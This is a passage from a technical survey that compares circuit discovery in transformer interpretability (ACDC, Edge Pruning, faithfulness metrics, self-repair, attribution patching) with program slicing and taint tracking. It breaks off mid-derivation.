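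Wang and colleagues used the circuit to design prompts that make GPT-2 fail more often. Since the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, they repeated both names by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model then preferred the wrong name on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

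### Automating the search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and visits the components from output to input. For each edge into a component, it does the following:

1. Replace the value on that edge with its value from the contrasting prompt. Edges removed earlier stay patched.
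2. Run the model and measure how far its predictions are from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.
3. Remove the edge permanently if this step raised the divergence by less than a threshold, τ. Otherwise restore it.

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests ACDC, an algorithm for finding circuits, on the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in the model, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

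Like ORBS, ACDC can give different results depending on the order in which it tests deletions. Suppose an output is 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. If ACDC tests the first input first, it removes it, because the output is still 1, and must then keep the second. If it tests the second input first, it keeps the first instead. A dependence-based slice would include both. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order affected their results.

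The replacement values can matter even more. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two small transformers built with Tracr, which compiles a known program into network weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it replaced them with activations from contrasting inputs. Conmy and colleagues still prefer contrasting inputs in general, because zeros can push a model into states it would never normally reach.

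ACDC is also slow because it tests every edge separately, and CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, has 3.88 million edges. Gradients can estimate the importance of all the edges at once, but less accurately.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train the selection instead. The model's weights stay fixed, and each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ gets an adjustable number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. Component $i$, which computes the function $f_i$, then outputs

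$$y_i = f_i\left(\sum_j z_{ji}\,y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\,\tilde{y}_j\right)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the contrasting one. Each component needs its own mixture, so the method stores the outputs separately instead of summing them in one residual stream. Training adjusts all the $z_{ji}$ together to match the full model's predictions while removing as many edges as possible. At the end, each number is rounded to 0 or 1.

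On IOI prompts with varied wording, Edge Pruning found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than those found by the next-best method, at equal faithfulness. It also recovered the correct circuits in two Tracr models. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B on a task of evaluating logical expressions. About 0.04% of the edges, or roughly 1,550, were enough to match the full model. They found one circuit for prompts with instructions and another for prompts with worked examples. The larger circuit contained 62.7% of the smaller one's edges, and each performed well on the other kind of prompt.

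### The same component at different positions

An attention head runs at every token position, much as an instruction in a loop runs on every iteration. The IOI circuit specifies where each head acts, but automated methods often include an edge either at every position or at none. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two problems with this. If an edge helps at one position and hurts at another, its scores can cancel, and the method may leave it out of the circuit. An edge with tiny effects at many positions can also outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

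On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between a ranking that let scores from different token positions cancel and one that did not. The difference between rankings from different samples of prompts was 3.9%.

Their method scores each edge separately at each position, again using a gradient estimate. It also scores the connections through which attention carries information between positions. The resulting Greater-Than circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than the position-blind ones and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction comes from how edges are counted, because an edge in a position-blind circuit counts once at every position.

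Positions are hard to compare when prompts differ in length, so Haklay and colleagues divide prompts into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can then both count as the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote and applied the labels. When it also received data on which tokens most affected the model under study, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-designed labels. The method requires the spans to appear in the same order in every prompt, which limits it to fairly uniform text.

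### A network that prunes circuits

All these methods start from scratch for each behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trained a single neural network to do the pruning, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to rewards for its actions. At each step, the pruning network can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges from GPT-2 small's graph, remove all the remaining edges out of one component, or stop. The reward increases as edges are removed but drops sharply if the circuit becomes too unfaithful. Faithfulness is 1 when the circuit's predictions match the full model's and 0 when they are no better than those of a graph with every edge removed.

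The twelve training tasks were four versions each of IOI, Greater-Than and completing the documentation of a Python function. Khadka then tested the network on seven new behaviours, with brief extra training on each. The table compares some of the results with ACDC's, with faithfulness in brackets. A run is one forward pass of GPT-2 small.

| Behaviour | ACDC edges | ACDC runs | MechRL edges | MechRL runs |
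|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,123 (0.96) | 2,528 |
| Greater-Than | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 464 (0.98) | 2,529 |
| Gendered pronoun (new) | 67 (0.94) | 4,155 | 390 (0.99) | 2,422 |
| Simple syllogism (new) | 108 (0.93) | 7,682 | 290 (0.92) | 2,446 |
| Capital of a country (new) | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 650 (0.89) | 2,364 |

ACDC found the smaller faithful circuit on nine of the ten behaviours that Khadka compared. On the tenth, capitals, neither method reached the target of 0.9, though MechRL came close. MechRL's run counts are lower, but they exclude about 600,000 runs for the original training and 40,000 for the extra training on each new behaviour, so MechRL doesn't save computation overall.

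The evidence that pruning skill transfers to new behaviours is stronger. Khadka also trained pruning networks from scratch on those behaviours, for more than twice as long as the extra training, and the circuits they found were still 1.3 to 3.3 times larger. However, MechRL doesn't search the whole graph. A gradient-based ranking first reduces it to 3,000 edges, so much of the selection happens before the pruning network starts.

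### Missing dependences and small effects

A slicer can drop line 7 from P because no dependence leads from it to the output, so deleting it can't change the output on any input. Circuit discovery also removes edges that affect the output, as long as their effect on one metric, measured over one set of prompts, stays below a threshold.

The smooth function G from the first section illustrates the difference. It multiplies twice the second input by a gate that depends on the first. A dependence-based slice of G's output contains every operation, whatever the input values. But if an analyst patches the second input from 7 to 9 while the first is 2, the output changes by about a millionth, so any practical threshold would remove the doubling from the circuit. When the first input is 5, the same patch raises the output from almost 14 to almost 18, and the doubling stays in the circuit.

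Slicing can remove any number of irrelevant instructions without harm, but each edge that ACDC removes can raise the KL divergence by almost τ, and these increases can add up. With τ at 0.001 and 32,000 edges, the total is only guaranteed to stay below 32, which allows almost completely wrong predictions. Researchers therefore have to measure the final circuit's faithfulness separately.

Some behaviours may not have a small circuit at this level of detail. Khadka wanted to include induction, but a faithful circuit became possible only with about 16,000 candidate edges, half of GPT-2 small's graph, though a better ranking of the edges might have reduced that number. The pruning network couldn't handle that many, so Khadka left induction out. The circuit sizes in the table therefore come from behaviours already known to fit within 3,000 edges.

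## How far a discovered circuit can be trusted as a slice

In a correct static slice, the chosen variable is guaranteed to take the same values as in the original program on every input for which the original halts. An analyst can therefore safely delete line 7 of program P.

The halting condition is needed because a slicer may drop a loop that doesn't affect the chosen value. If line 7 were a loop that never ended when the first input was 9, the slice would leave it out and output 14 on (9, 7), while P would run forever. A transformer's forward pass always finishes, so this exception doesn't arise.

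The guarantee also holds no matter what replaces the removed code. Line 7 sets r5, but no later line reads it, so an analyst could set r5 to any number.

Circuit discovery offers neither assurance. Researchers replace everything outside the circuit with particular values, then measure how closely the circuit matches the full model on average over a sample of prompts.

### What a faithfulness score measures

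Many studies use the normalised score given by Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the average logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the contrasting prompt. $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component patched.

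Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the fully patched model has −1. A circuit that reaches 3 scores (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Some components lower the logit of the correct answer, as heads 10.7 and 11.10 do in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. A circuit that leaves them out might reach 5, which gives a score of 1.2. The second circuit is no closer to the full model than the first, since each circuit's logit difference is off by 1.

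A circuit can also get a perfect score despite large errors. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on every prompt. A circuit that gives 9 on half the prompts and −1 on the rest averages 4, so it scores exactly 1 even though it ranks the wrong answer above the right one half the time.

The score becomes unstable when its denominator, the difference between the full model's result and the fully patched model's, is small. If the full model reaches 0.3 and the fully patched one 0.2, circuits that reach 0.35 and 0.15 score 1.5 and −0.5. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem on two versions of the Greater-Than task in Pythia-160M. The paper's score has the same kind of denominator, and it went above 1.5 or below −0.5 for every method tested. A random ranking of the heads gave equally unstable scores, so the paper attributes the instability to the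 small denominator rather than to the methods.

### The test changes the result

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that a circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on seemingly minor details of how researchers replace activations in the rest of the model. They concluded that the choice of replacement values partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, replacement values from similar sentences with other names still indicate that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. If the replacement values are zeros, the circuit also has to determine that a name should come next.

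The choice of replacement values can have a very large effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) added the same kind of edges to a small core circuit in Pythia-1.4B under three kinds of replacement. Accuracy rose by 76 percentage points with values from contrasting prompts, 14 points with average values, and 0.4 points with zeros. With zeros, the larger models were still close to chance even with the extra edges.

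A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers test only the edges they report. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This is like reporting a four-line slice but testing the whole of every function that contains one of those lines. In Pythia-1.4B, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the core circuit's accuracy was 85 points higher with these extra edges than with only the selected ones.

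A faithfulness test measures whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour. A necessity test removes the circuit, keeps everything else, and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Many published circuits fail strict tests that combine sufficiency and necessity, according to Bayat Makou and colleagues, who cite work by Shi and colleagues and by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in 2024. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also found that the IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

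### Backup components

Removing components one at a time can miss a dependence if something else takes over. This also happens in programs with redundant code:

```
(1) r1 = input0
(2) r2 = r1 * 2
(3) if r2 != 0 go to (5)
(4) r2 = r1 + r1
(5) output r2
```

On input 3, line 2 computes 6 and the program skips line 4. Suppose a register holds 0 until some line sets it. If an analyst deletes line 2, the test at line 3 fails, line 4 runs, and the output is still 6. Deleting only line 4 doesn't change the output either. Neither line seems to matter when deleted alone, but deleting both changes the output to 0.

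Repeatedly deleting lines starting from the top leaves lines 1, 4 and 5, while starting from the bottom leaves lines 1, 2 and 5. The first program is correct on every input, but it doesn't contain the line that computed the answer in the original run. A dependence-based slice keeps all five lines, because both definitions of r2 can reach line 5 and the test at line 3 determines which one does.

GPT-2 small's backup name movers similarly take over when researchers disable the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how easy these backups are to overlook. It first ranks heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. The eight known backups score 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 means they rank no higher than other heads and 1 means they all rank at the top. It then ranks heads by how much their importance grows after the three main name movers are removed, and the backups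 score 0.94.

Researchers call this compensation self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), following earlier work by Rushing and Nanda, measures it with

$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx -DE + \text{self-repair}$$

where $DE$ is the head's direct effect on the logit difference. If a head directly adds 2 but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, self-repair is 1.5. An analyst who looked only at the drop would understate the head's contribution by three quarters.

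Self-repair can happen without a dedicated backup. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of it to the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream, and part to neurons that normally erase some of a head's output and have less to erase once the head is removed. In GPT-2 XL, *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve the answer from earlier text, and other parts of the model restored 0.97 logits of the lost margin. Of this, 0.51 came from a net change in heads and MLP layers outside the group known to suppress copying. Some compensation also appeared in Pythia-410M when the heads stayed active but had their weights rounded to four bits, so it can occur without deletion.

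*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that many components oppose the main heads all the time, rather than responding to damage. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to the logit difference and another head always subtracts half of that, for a total of 2. If we remove the name mover, both contributions fall to 0, so the total drops by 2 instead of 4. The formula then gives a self-repair of 2, although nothing has replaced the name mover's contribution. On IOI, all seven heads that fit the paper's model opposed the main heads in this way.

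The net change of 0.51 logits in GPT-2 XL could come from components that start helping or from components that stop opposing. In both cases, removing a head understates how much it contributes in the intact model.

### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

When a network has backup components, several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. If a computation has ten stages and either of two components can carry out each stage, there are 2^10 = 1,024 smallest circuits, and some pairs of them share no components.

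Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that this happens in small networks trained on Boolean functions, where they could check every candidate. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the results, a network could have several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched its internal states. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

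*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) similarly found two subgraphs of a language model that each achieved perfect accuracy on IOI but shared only 4.1% of their combined edges.

The paper uses this result to criticise the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025 to compare methods on shared tasks. MIB gives higher scores to circuits that perform well with few components. This is reasonable for comparing how well methods compress a behaviour, but a high score doesn't show that a method found the only mechanism, or the one the model normally uses.

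A method's rank on the MIB benchmark may not carry over to other tests either. A version of EAP-IG, which estimates the importance of edges from gradients, had the best average performance on MIB. On a copying task, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC, the edge-by-edge search from the previous section, using circuits of the same size. In the four larger models they studied, EAP-IG's circuits were right on 2% to 15% of prompts, while ACDC's were right on 88% to 96%.

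### Different circuits, same mechanism

A difference between two circuits may reflect different computations in the model or different choices by the search algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by changing the words in the prompts while keeping the task the same. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model had to produce the target.

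The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times for each condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The table covers the four models that could do the task reliably. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. The last two columns show how much accuracy rose when the researchers added the edges found in only one condition to the edges shared by all five.

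| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Circuits from different bands differ only slightly more than circuits from repeated runs on the same band. Edges that look specific to rare words help almost as much with common ones. In a separate test, Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the final position from one prompt to another. The model then gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

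To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised table after another. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. In those models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Even so, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words were right on 92.1% of prompts with more common words, but circuits found on more common words were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. The pattern mostly reversed on a second task, subject-verb agreement. Rarer words in the input could not reduce a static slice's accuracy in this way.

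Removing any one of the circuits brought accuracy to zero or very close to it, so they all passed the necessity test. But in the four larger models, 52% to 79% of a circuit's edges were missing from at least one other circuit that worked equally well for the same band. A circuit can therefore be necessary as a whole without each of its edges being necessary. Keeping only the edges that appear in most of several runs raised accuracy by about five points and better shows which edges are stable.

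### One circuit, different mechanisms

The opposite mistake is also possible, because one circuit can combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition problems, questions about which object is in which box, and an equal mixture of the two. Each circuit contained the top 5% of the model's edges. Their faithfulness scores were:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
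|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit combines two mechanisms, which can be seen from its edges but not from its scores, because it scores well on both tasks. Only 28% of its edges appear in both of the separate circuits, while 15% appear only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the box circuit.

The same thing can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject matter of four tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. A one-way failure is ambiguous, because one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may be different mechanisms that partly overlap. The seven pairs that failed both ways are much better evidence of different mechanisms. Structural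 overlap was a poorer guide, with a median of 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that didn't transfer.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by the edges that seem to matter for each prompt, then finding a circuit for each group. The grouping separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases, and in four of them the resulting circuits also worked on clearly different prompts. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

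A merged circuit resembles the observation-based slice of program P that had to work on both (5, 7) and (2, 7). But that slice keeps the test at line 5, so a reader can see when each definition of r3 applies. The merged circuit is a list of edges and doesn't include an equivalent condition.

### Finding circuits without contrasting prompts

Zhang and colleagues try to make circuits more consistent by removing the need for contrasting prompts. They write 100 examples of a task, with five paraphrases of each, and calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error (the gradient). They average the gradients over the paraphrases to reduce the influence of wording, then use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in the gradients within each layer. The heads that contribute most to those directions rank highest.

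On GPT-2 small, the method's ten highest-ranked heads for indirect object identification (IOI) all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, though the average over three runs was 9.3 out of ten. Only 16 of the top 26 heads were in that circuit, and the method tended to miss induction heads and duplicate-token heads. On Pythia-160M, the components it labelled as specific to IOI had almost no effect on the task.

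The agreement with the hand-found circuit at the top of the list is encouraging, but it counts as success only if that circuit is the right standard, and another circuit might work just as well. The search avoids having to choose contrasting prompts, but the evaluation still patches in activations from such prompts, so its results depend on that choice.

### What an approximate account concedes

Researchers can reply that they never intended a circuit to be a slice. Bayat Makou and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of performance on a task, and they accept that the result depends on the method. A sound slice of a transformer would contain almost every component, so it would tell an analyst very little. An approximate causal account can be useful without covering every input. For example, Wang and colleagues used their IOI circuit to design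 prompts that made GPT-2 fail more often.

This reply is reasonable, but it gives up the inference that makes a slice valuable to someone checking a program, which is that an instruction missing from a correct slice cannot affect the chosen value. A head missing from a circuit may have a backup role, matter on other prompts, or belong to another circuit that works equally well. An auditor therefore couldn't show that a model never uses a certain piece of information by pointing out that the circuit leaves it out.

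*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) recovers part of the guarantee for vision models. Its algorithms use neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full model on every input in a continuous region, such as all small changes to an image. They can also prove agreement when activations outside the circuit are replaced with any values in a continuous range. Unlike a slice's guarantee, both hold only within those ranges. Deleting line 7 of P, for example, is safe for every input and every value of r5.

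## Taint tracking, gradients and attribution patching

Taint tracking follows data forward from a program's inputs, whereas slicing works backward from an output to whatever could have affected it. An analyst marks chosen inputs and runs the program, and the tracking tool marks every value computed from marked data. Security researchers use it to check, for example, whether network data can become the destination of a jump.

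In a neural network, gradients can show both whether and how strongly one quantity affects another. Attribution patching uses them to estimate the results of activation patching without a separate run for each component.

### Sources, rules and sinks

Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010), in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, divide a taint policy into three parts:

- **Introduction rules** specify the sources. A policy might mark everything that arrives from the network but nothing from a trusted configuration file.
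- **Propagation rules** specify how each kind of instruction passes marks on. A constant has no mark, a copy keeps the mark of the original, and a sum or product gets a mark if either operand has one.
- **Checking rules** specify what happens at the sinks, the places where marked data could do harm. An attack detector may halt the program if the destination of a jump has a mark.

In one example, a program reads the number 20, doubles it, adds 5 and jumps to address 45. The taint mark passes from 20 to 40 to 45, so the detector halts the program before the jump.

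A mark can also record which source it came from. On inputs (5, 7), program P gives:

| Line | Result | Marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1 = 5 | input0 |
| 2 | r2 = 7 | input1 |
| 3 | r4 = 14 | input1 |
| 4 | r3 = 0 | none |
| 6 | r3 = 14 | input1 |
| 7 | r5 = 12 | input0, input1 |
| 8 | output 14 | input1 |

The output has only the second input's mark. Line 6 ran because of the first input, but these rules don't pass a mark from a test to the instructions it controls. (The next section covers such implicit flows.) On inputs (2, 7), the output is the constant from line 4 and has no mark.

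### Overtainting and undertainting

An analysis overtaints when it marks a value that doesn't derive from a source, and undertaints when it misses a real flow. In attack detection, overtainting causes false alarms and undertainting lets attacks go undetected.

Overtainting often happens because each rule covers only one instruction at a time. For example, x86 compilers commonly set a register to zero by taking its exclusive-or with itself. The result is always 0, but the general rule marks it if the register was marked. Some tools recognise this pattern, but they would need further rules for cases such as s = a + b followed by t = s − b, where t gets b's mark although b has cancelled out. Since the basic rules never remove marks, more and more values become marked as a program runs.

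Table lookups force a choice between the two errors. In the jump table from earlier, the program uses r1, which comes from the input, to read a destination from memory into r2. If a load passes on only the mark of the stored value, r2 has no mark, because the compiler wrote the table. In a program that doesn't check the index, an attacker could then choose where execution goes without raising an alarm. If a load also passes on the mark of the address, harmless programs raise alarms too. Schwartz and colleagues give the example of tcpdump, which displays network traffic. It uses the first byte of each packet to look up the function that prints the packet, so almost every run would raise a false alarm.

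Yes-or-no marks would be even less informative in a transformer. Softmax gives every visible position a positive weight, so a single attention layer would spread one token's mark to every later position.

### Derivatives for programs

NNSlicer applied program slicing to neural networks. Researchers have also borrowed gradients from neural networks and used them instead of taint marks to track data flow in programs.

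Suppose a program computes y = 8a + b/8. Taint rules mark y with both a and b, while the derivatives, 8 and 1/8, show that a has far more influence. Derivatives also combine correctly across instructions, so in the example with s and t, the derivative of t with respect to b is 1 − 1 = 0.

The difficulty is that programs are full of operations on whole numbers, such as remainders and bit shifts, that have no ordinary derivative. Ryan, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Fine Grained Dataflow Tracking with Proximal Gradients*, get round this with a method called proximal gradient analysis (PGA). It builds on the proximal operator from optimisation theory:

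$$\text{prox}_f(x) = \arg\min_y \left( f(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - y\rVert^2 \right)$$

The operator finds a point $y$ where $f$ is small, with a penalty for moving far from $x$. For tracking data flow, a rise in $f$ matters as much as a fall, so Ryan and colleagues instead look for the nearby point where $f$ changes most:

$$\arg\min_y \left( -|f(x) - f(y)| + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - y\rVert^2 \right)$$

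The method tests only a few values of $y$, at evenly spaced steps from $x$. The step size is the derivative already computed for $x$ with respect to the source. The new derivative is the change in $f$ between $x$ and the chosen point, divided by the number of steps between them.

For example, a program might multiply its input by 4 and then take the remainder after division by 4. The result is always 0, so it carries no information about the input, but a taint rule would still mark it as tainted. If the input is 0, the derivative after the multiplication is 4, so PGA tests the remainder at 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. It is 0 every time, so the new derivative is 0. If the program multiplied by 2 instead, PGA would first test the remainder at 2, where it is 2, and would correctly report a flow.

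Ryan and colleagues tested PGA on seven programs that process files. The sources were the bytes of a small input file, and the sinks were the values each program tests at its branches. To estimate the true flows, they changed each byte in ten ways and recorded which sinks changed, keeping only the runs that followed the original path. The table gives F1 scores for PGA and two taint trackers, DataFlowSanitizer and Libdft.

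| Program | DataFlowSanitizer | Libdft | PGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| minigzip | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| djpeg | 0.37 | timed out | 0.69 |
| mutool | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| xmllint | 0.76 | timed out | 0.92 |
| objdump | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| strip | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| size | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.74 |

PGA beats DataFlowSanitizer by 0.20 on average, and all of this gain comes from precision. DataFlowSanitizer has higher recall on every program. On djpeg, for example, DataFlowSanitizer finds all the flows and PGA finds 83%, but only 22% of the flows DataFlowSanitizer reports are real, compared with 60% for PGA. PGA therefore overtaints less but undertaints more. The test also somewhat favours PGA, because it counts a real flow as a false alarm if none of the ten changes revealed it.

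Ryan and colleagues found 22 bugs by changing the input bytes with the largest derivatives at risky operations, such as memory allocations. When they guided the same search with taint marks, which don't rank the bytes, they found 15 of those bugs.

### A network that imitates the program

She, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Neutaint*, don't differentiate the program at all. They train a small neural network to imitate it, then take gradients through the network. For each program, they collect about 2,000 inputs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates test inputs by repeatedly altering existing ones, and record how each branch test comes out. The network learns to predict these outcomes from the bytes of the input. The influence of byte $j$ is then

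$$S_j = \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_j}\right|$$

where $f_i$ is the network's prediction for test $i$.

She and colleagues used this to look for "hot bytes", the parts of a file that most affect which branches a program takes. To score the results, they assumed that the hot bytes are those in structural parts of the file, such as headers. Across six programs, an average of 68% of the bytes Neutaint ranked in the top 5% were hot. Libdft averaged 58%, but it couldn't finish on libjpeg, where Neutaint scored only 29%. On the five programs both completed, Neutaint averaged 76%.

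Neutaint was also faster than Libdft, by about 40 times when run on a GPU and 10 times on a CPU. These figures include the time spent training the network but not collecting the data. They are for analyzing the whole set of inputs, so they don't show that Neutaint would be faster for a single run.

A network can predict a program's behaviour well without having learned how each input affects each test. When Ryan, She and colleagues evaluated Neutaint on individual flows, its F1 scores were between 0.004 and 0.12. When they repeated the hot-byte experiment, however, Neutaint scored 64.3% and PGA 43.8%. Neutaint suits the search for hot bytes because it learns from many runs and adds up influence over all the branches. PGA follows one run through the program's actual instructions, which suits questions about a particular byte and a particular branch.

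### Estimating a patch from a gradient

Patching the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time takes 144 runs per prompt. In 2023, Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a substitute that takes less compute.

Let $a$ be the component's activation on the original prompt and $a + \delta$ its activation on the contrasting one. If $M$ is the metric as a function of this activation, the patch changes it by $M(a+\delta) - M(a)$. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there, gives

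$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

Attribution patching keeps only the first term, the gradient times the size of the patch. The second term depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The remainder $\Phi$ covers everything else.

One forward pass on each prompt gives $a$ and $\delta$ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. PGA's prototype carries derivatives forward from one input byte at a time, so it must run the program once per byte. A backward pass suits attribution patching better because it starts from the output, and there are thousands of components but only one metric.

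The estimate is exact if $M$ is linear between $a$ and $a+\delta$. In the smooth function G from the first section, raising the second input from 7 to 9 while the first is 5 changes the output by 4. The gradient is 2 and the input changes by 2, so attribution patching also gives 4.

If the first input moves from 5 to 2 while the second stays at 7, the output falls from almost 14 to almost 0. But the sigmoid is nearly flat at 5, so the gradient there is only 0.000043. Multiplying it by the input change of −3 gives an estimated output change of −0.00013, about 100,000 times too small. Adding the second-order term changes the estimate to only −0.002. Using the gradient at 2 wouldn't help either, because the sigmoid is just as flat there.

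This is a numerical form of undertainting. Attribution patching finds almost no flow from the first input of G, just as taint tracking found none from the first input of P. Attention heads can have the same problem. If a head already gives one position nearly all of its weight, small changes to the attention scores barely affect the output, though a large change could move that weight to another position.

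Attribution patching can also give a nonzero estimate when the true effect is zero. If $M(a) = (a-1)^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 2, the metric is 1 before and after, so the true effect is 0. The gradient at 0 is −2, so the estimate is −2 × 2 = −4. The second-order Taylor term is +4, and adding it corrects the estimate to 0.

### Following the whole path

The estimate for G fails because it uses the slope at one point to predict a change that happens elsewhere. We can instead move the activation gradually from $a$ to $a + \delta$ and add up the slopes along the way:

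$$\int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\cdot\delta\;dt = M(a+\delta) - M(a)$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this recovers the exact effect of the patch. The method is called integrated gradients. In practice it samples the slope at a limited number of points. For G, dividing the path from 5 to 2 into equal steps and taking the slope at the middle of each one gives:

| Steps | Estimated change |
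|---|---|
| 3 | −35.0 |
| 5 | −21.4 |
| 10 | −13.5 |
| 30 | −14.0 |

Nearly all the change happens close to 3.5, where the slope reaches 35. With few steps, the estimate depends heavily on whether a sample lands there.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so moving each one separately in ten steps takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. A faster variant, EAP-IG, moves all the activations together, so the same ten steps cover the whole model, but its scores can differ from the effects of patching each input alone. Suppose the first input of G moves from 5 to 2 while the second moves from 7 to 9. Patching them separately changes the output by −14 and +4. On the joint path, the gate closes when the second input reaches 8, so EAP-IG attributes −16 to the first input and +2 to the second. These add up to the true joint change of −14.

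EAP-IG builds on edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced to score connections instead of components. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimate is the change in $u$'s output between the two prompts times the gradient at $v$'s input. One backward pass gives the gradients needed for every edge.

Attribution patching can be inaccurate when a patch moves a component into a region with a very different slope, or when positive and negative effects cancel in the gradient. AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to fix both problems without following a path. It treats the softmax in attention separately and drops some of the contributions to the gradient.

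### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, argue that such repairs target the wrong source of error, because most of the error comes from how later layers respond to the patch. The Hessian in the second term depends on everything between the patched component and the output. For an MLP neuron with input $z$ and activation function $f$, a correction based only on the neuron would be $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$. Across three families of models, they found that the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, with a correlation of only 0.04 between the two. Using the neuron's curvature as a correction produced errors of more than 750%.

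This is convincing for attention heads, since a head's output enters the residual stream linearly and any curvature must arise later. The evidence is weaker for neurons. Writing $M$ as a function of the neuron's output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = M'(f(z))\,f''(z) + M''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2$$

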